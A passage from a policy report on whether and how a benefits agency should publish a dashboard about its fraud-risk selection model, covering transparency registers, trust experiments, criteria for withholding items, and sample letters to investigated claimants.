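| Dutch national register | The same, with status and date of last change | 1,450 entries in June 2026; voluntary, with many empty fields | About 400 visitors a week in 2023 | No |
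| UK transparency records | Purpose and workings | 125 records in 2026; compulsory for central government | Little | No |
| Waymo's safety page | Crash rates against human drivers | All its driverless miles, a few months late | Press reports and outside analysis | Partly, through successive totals |

Like the EU's database of moderation decisions, Waymo's page reports what a system did. Its advantage is that crashes are hard to hide and can be compared with those of human drivers. The agency would need its own investigators to establish that an investigation was unfounded, and it may have no human baseline to compare its system with.

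### Experiments on trust

Telling people about safeguards seems to do little to increase trust. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest) reports two survey experiments in which some participants read about ethical measures, such as legal compliance, human oversight and protection against discrimination. This information had little or no effect on trust or on support for the project. Participants' existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers much better.

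Horvath, James and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK about AI systems for processing visas and parking permits, and varied the features of each system. More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable, but had less effect on whether people thought it fair. This result is more positive than Kleizen and colleagues', perhaps because the format makes it easy to compare systems feature by feature, whereas a claimant reading an official web page has nothing to compare the system with.

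Explanations may build more trust than general openness. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested the two separately in scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible, though the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. René Kizilcec's experiment with 103 students on an online course suggests that explanations matter most to people who get bad news. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the marking system more if they learned how it worked, but too much detail reduced their trust again. The explanation made no difference to students who got the mark they expected.

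People also judge a government's motives. Devine reports experiments in five countries, none of them about AI, in which people's trust in a government depended most on whether it acted in citizens' interests. If that applies to the agency, publishing how quickly it restores wrongly stopped payments may build more trust than describing its ethics process.

None of these studies tested a monitoring dashboard, and no other published experiment seems to have tested one. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated how Britain's transparency records affect public trust in March 2026, but its progress page gives no results. Even a positive result would apply to descriptions of systems, not to figures on how they behave.

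The agency could run its own test, but it should not simply ask which page people trust more. It could show people one of two designs, with either good or bad results for paper claimants. The results might look like this, with trust measured from 0 to 10:

| | Trust when 60% of paper investigations are unfounded | Trust when 80% are | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page that opens with the overall total | 6.6 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
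| Page that opens with results by group | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The first page produces more trust on average (6.5 against 5.0), but readers hardly notice when the system gets worse. The second page is better because it helps them tell a good system from a bad one. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, 200 people in each of the four groups would probably be enough to detect a gap this large between the designs.

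### The case for and against publishing

The best argument for publication is that outsiders can find faults the agency has missed. An advice charity might notice that most of its clients who faced unfounded investigations had submitted translated documents, and it could use the monthly figures to check whether other paper claimants had the same problem. Outsiders can also request documents, but this is slow. When Bagchi requested impact assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities, eight missed the legal deadline.

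Publishing the dashboard can also change what officials do before anyone reads it. A manager who knows that next month's figure will be public has a reason to investigate a rise early.

Even if few people look at the dashboard, one journalist or charity worker who reads it carefully can help thousands of claimants. But the Open Government Partnership notes that the British public may not actively seek out information about algorithms, so the agency can't assume that it has informed claimants just by publishing a web page.

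A more serious objection is that agencies can use publication as advertising. An agency can register a system, list its benefits and point to the entry whenever someone complains. The Dutch entries that list hardly any drawbacks show how easily this happens, even without bad intentions. This would be harder if the regulator chose a fixed set of indicators in advance.

Bad news may also reduce trust, and people who learn about the risks of government AI tend to trust it less. If the model is unfair, that is the right reaction. But some people may stop claiming benefits they are entitled to because they fear an investigation. The agency can reduce this problem by explaining what happens to people whose claims are in order. An agency that publishes honest figures may also look worse than one that publishes nothing, unless all thirteen agencies have to publish.

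On balance, the agency should publish the dashboard, because the people affected by the model's mistakes have a right to know how often it makes them. But the agency should not promise the board that publishing will increase public trust.

### Deciding what to publish

The agency should start by assuming that it will publish every item on the dashboard, and then ask five questions about each one:

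1. **Could someone learn something about an individual?** If so, combine the figures. Suppose the agency publishes results for 100 paper claimants and for the 97 who are under 80. Anyone can subtract to get the results for the other three. If all three claims contained errors, a neighbour who knows that one of the three was investigated also knows the outcome. The agency could set a minimum group size of ten, withhold any group in which everyone had the same result, and check that nobody can recover a hidden figure by subtraction.
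2. **Would it help someone with a false claim avoid selection?** If so, the board and the regulator should see it, but the public should not. Telling people that the model checks income against tax records may simply make them report their income correctly. Telling them the exact cut-off and the weight of each factor could help them get a false claim through.
3. **Would it help someone attack the system?** Keep security weaknesses for the regulator until the agency has fixed them.
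4. **Is the figure final?** If not, delay it and publish the date when it will appear. Results for claims selected in March could appear in June, once every case has had 60 days to close.
5. **Does a contract forbid publication?** The agency should settle this with the software firm before it buys the model.

The Dutch government accepts the second reason. Its letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie, 2025), allows organisations to leave out risk indicators that people could manipulate, provided they can justify doing so. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* has its own framework for exemptions.

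Secrecy of this kind would also have hidden the fault with translated documents, so the claims department should not decide alone what to withhold. The board's chair could approve each exception and set a date for reviewing it. The agency should then publish a list of what it has withheld, with reasons.

For the benefits agency, the procedure might produce this:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unfounded share for online and paper claims, with counts, intervals and unfinished cases | Publish monthly, once cases have had 60 days to close |
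| New model versions and changes to the training objective | Publish on the day they take effect |
| Results by age, language or district | Combine into yearly figures if the groups are small |
| Cut-off score and weights | Keep for the board and the regulator; review when the version retires |
| Case files and traces | Keep for the board and the regulator |
| Security weaknesses | Keep for the regulator; publish a summary after the repair |
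| Serious incidents | Publish a short notice at once, unless the authority objects, and the cause when the investigation ends |
| The board's decisions, reasons and dissents | Publish after each meeting, without personal details |

An agency should announce an incident without waiting for a complete explanation. In the case of the translated documents, the agency could have announced that it had found a possible fault on the day it stopped selecting paper claims, and told the people affected how to ask for a review.

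### What an investigated claimant should find

A letter matters more than a web page to someone under investigation. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, research with members of the British public, found that when the stakes are high, people think it more important to get information before or when they deal with an algorithm. The letter should also explain how to reach a human. In a survey reported in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them.

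The Dutch letter to parliament requires, at a minimum, that if risk selection led to a check and the check leads to a decision, the decision must mention the selection. Preferably, the decision should also explain the selection's role and link to the register or the organisation's website. However, the public services questioned for a study commissioned by their own network did not mention risk selection in their decisions, though some were working on it, according to Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026).

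This minimum has a gap, because it applies only when the check leads to a decision. At the benefits agency, 300 of the 500 people investigated each month have done nothing wrong, and some of them might never learn why an investigator called. The AI Act's duty is broader. Once it applies, deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The agency can simply write to all 500. For claim 48213, which the model selected on 4 March, the first letter might read:

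> On 4 March a computer model selected your claim for a check. This does not mean you have done anything wrong. Last month, we checked 500 claims that the model had selected, and 300 were in order. An investigator will look at your claim and decide the result. We will write to you before we change your payments. You can ask to see or correct the information we used, speak to a person or make a complaint. We can explain this letter in your language.

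When the investigation ends, a second letter should give the result, the main reason for the selection and the date when any stopped payments will resume. The agency may have to leave out details that would help people make false claims, but it can usually give a specific reason, such as "your address differed from the one in the housing register". The Dutch government doubts whether all its services could give personal reasons, because they would have to change many systems and translate technical output into simple language, but the task is much easier for an agency that sends 500 letters a month.

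In the Dutch study, services said they did not store or share risk selections, which helps protect people from being treated as suspects elsewhere. The agency has to keep its logs for appeals, but it can forbid staff to use the selections for anything else.

Both letters should link to a public page with the model's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, its current version and the results for each group. A paper claimant whose investigation began in July under version 2.2 should be able to read on that page that 68 per cent of such investigations were unfounded that summer, and that the board later returned paper claims to version 2.1. This would give her or her adviser a good reason to ask for a review, although it would not prove that her own investigation was unjustified. Because many paper claimants may not use the internet, the agency should send a printed copy to anyone who asks and to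 local advice charities.
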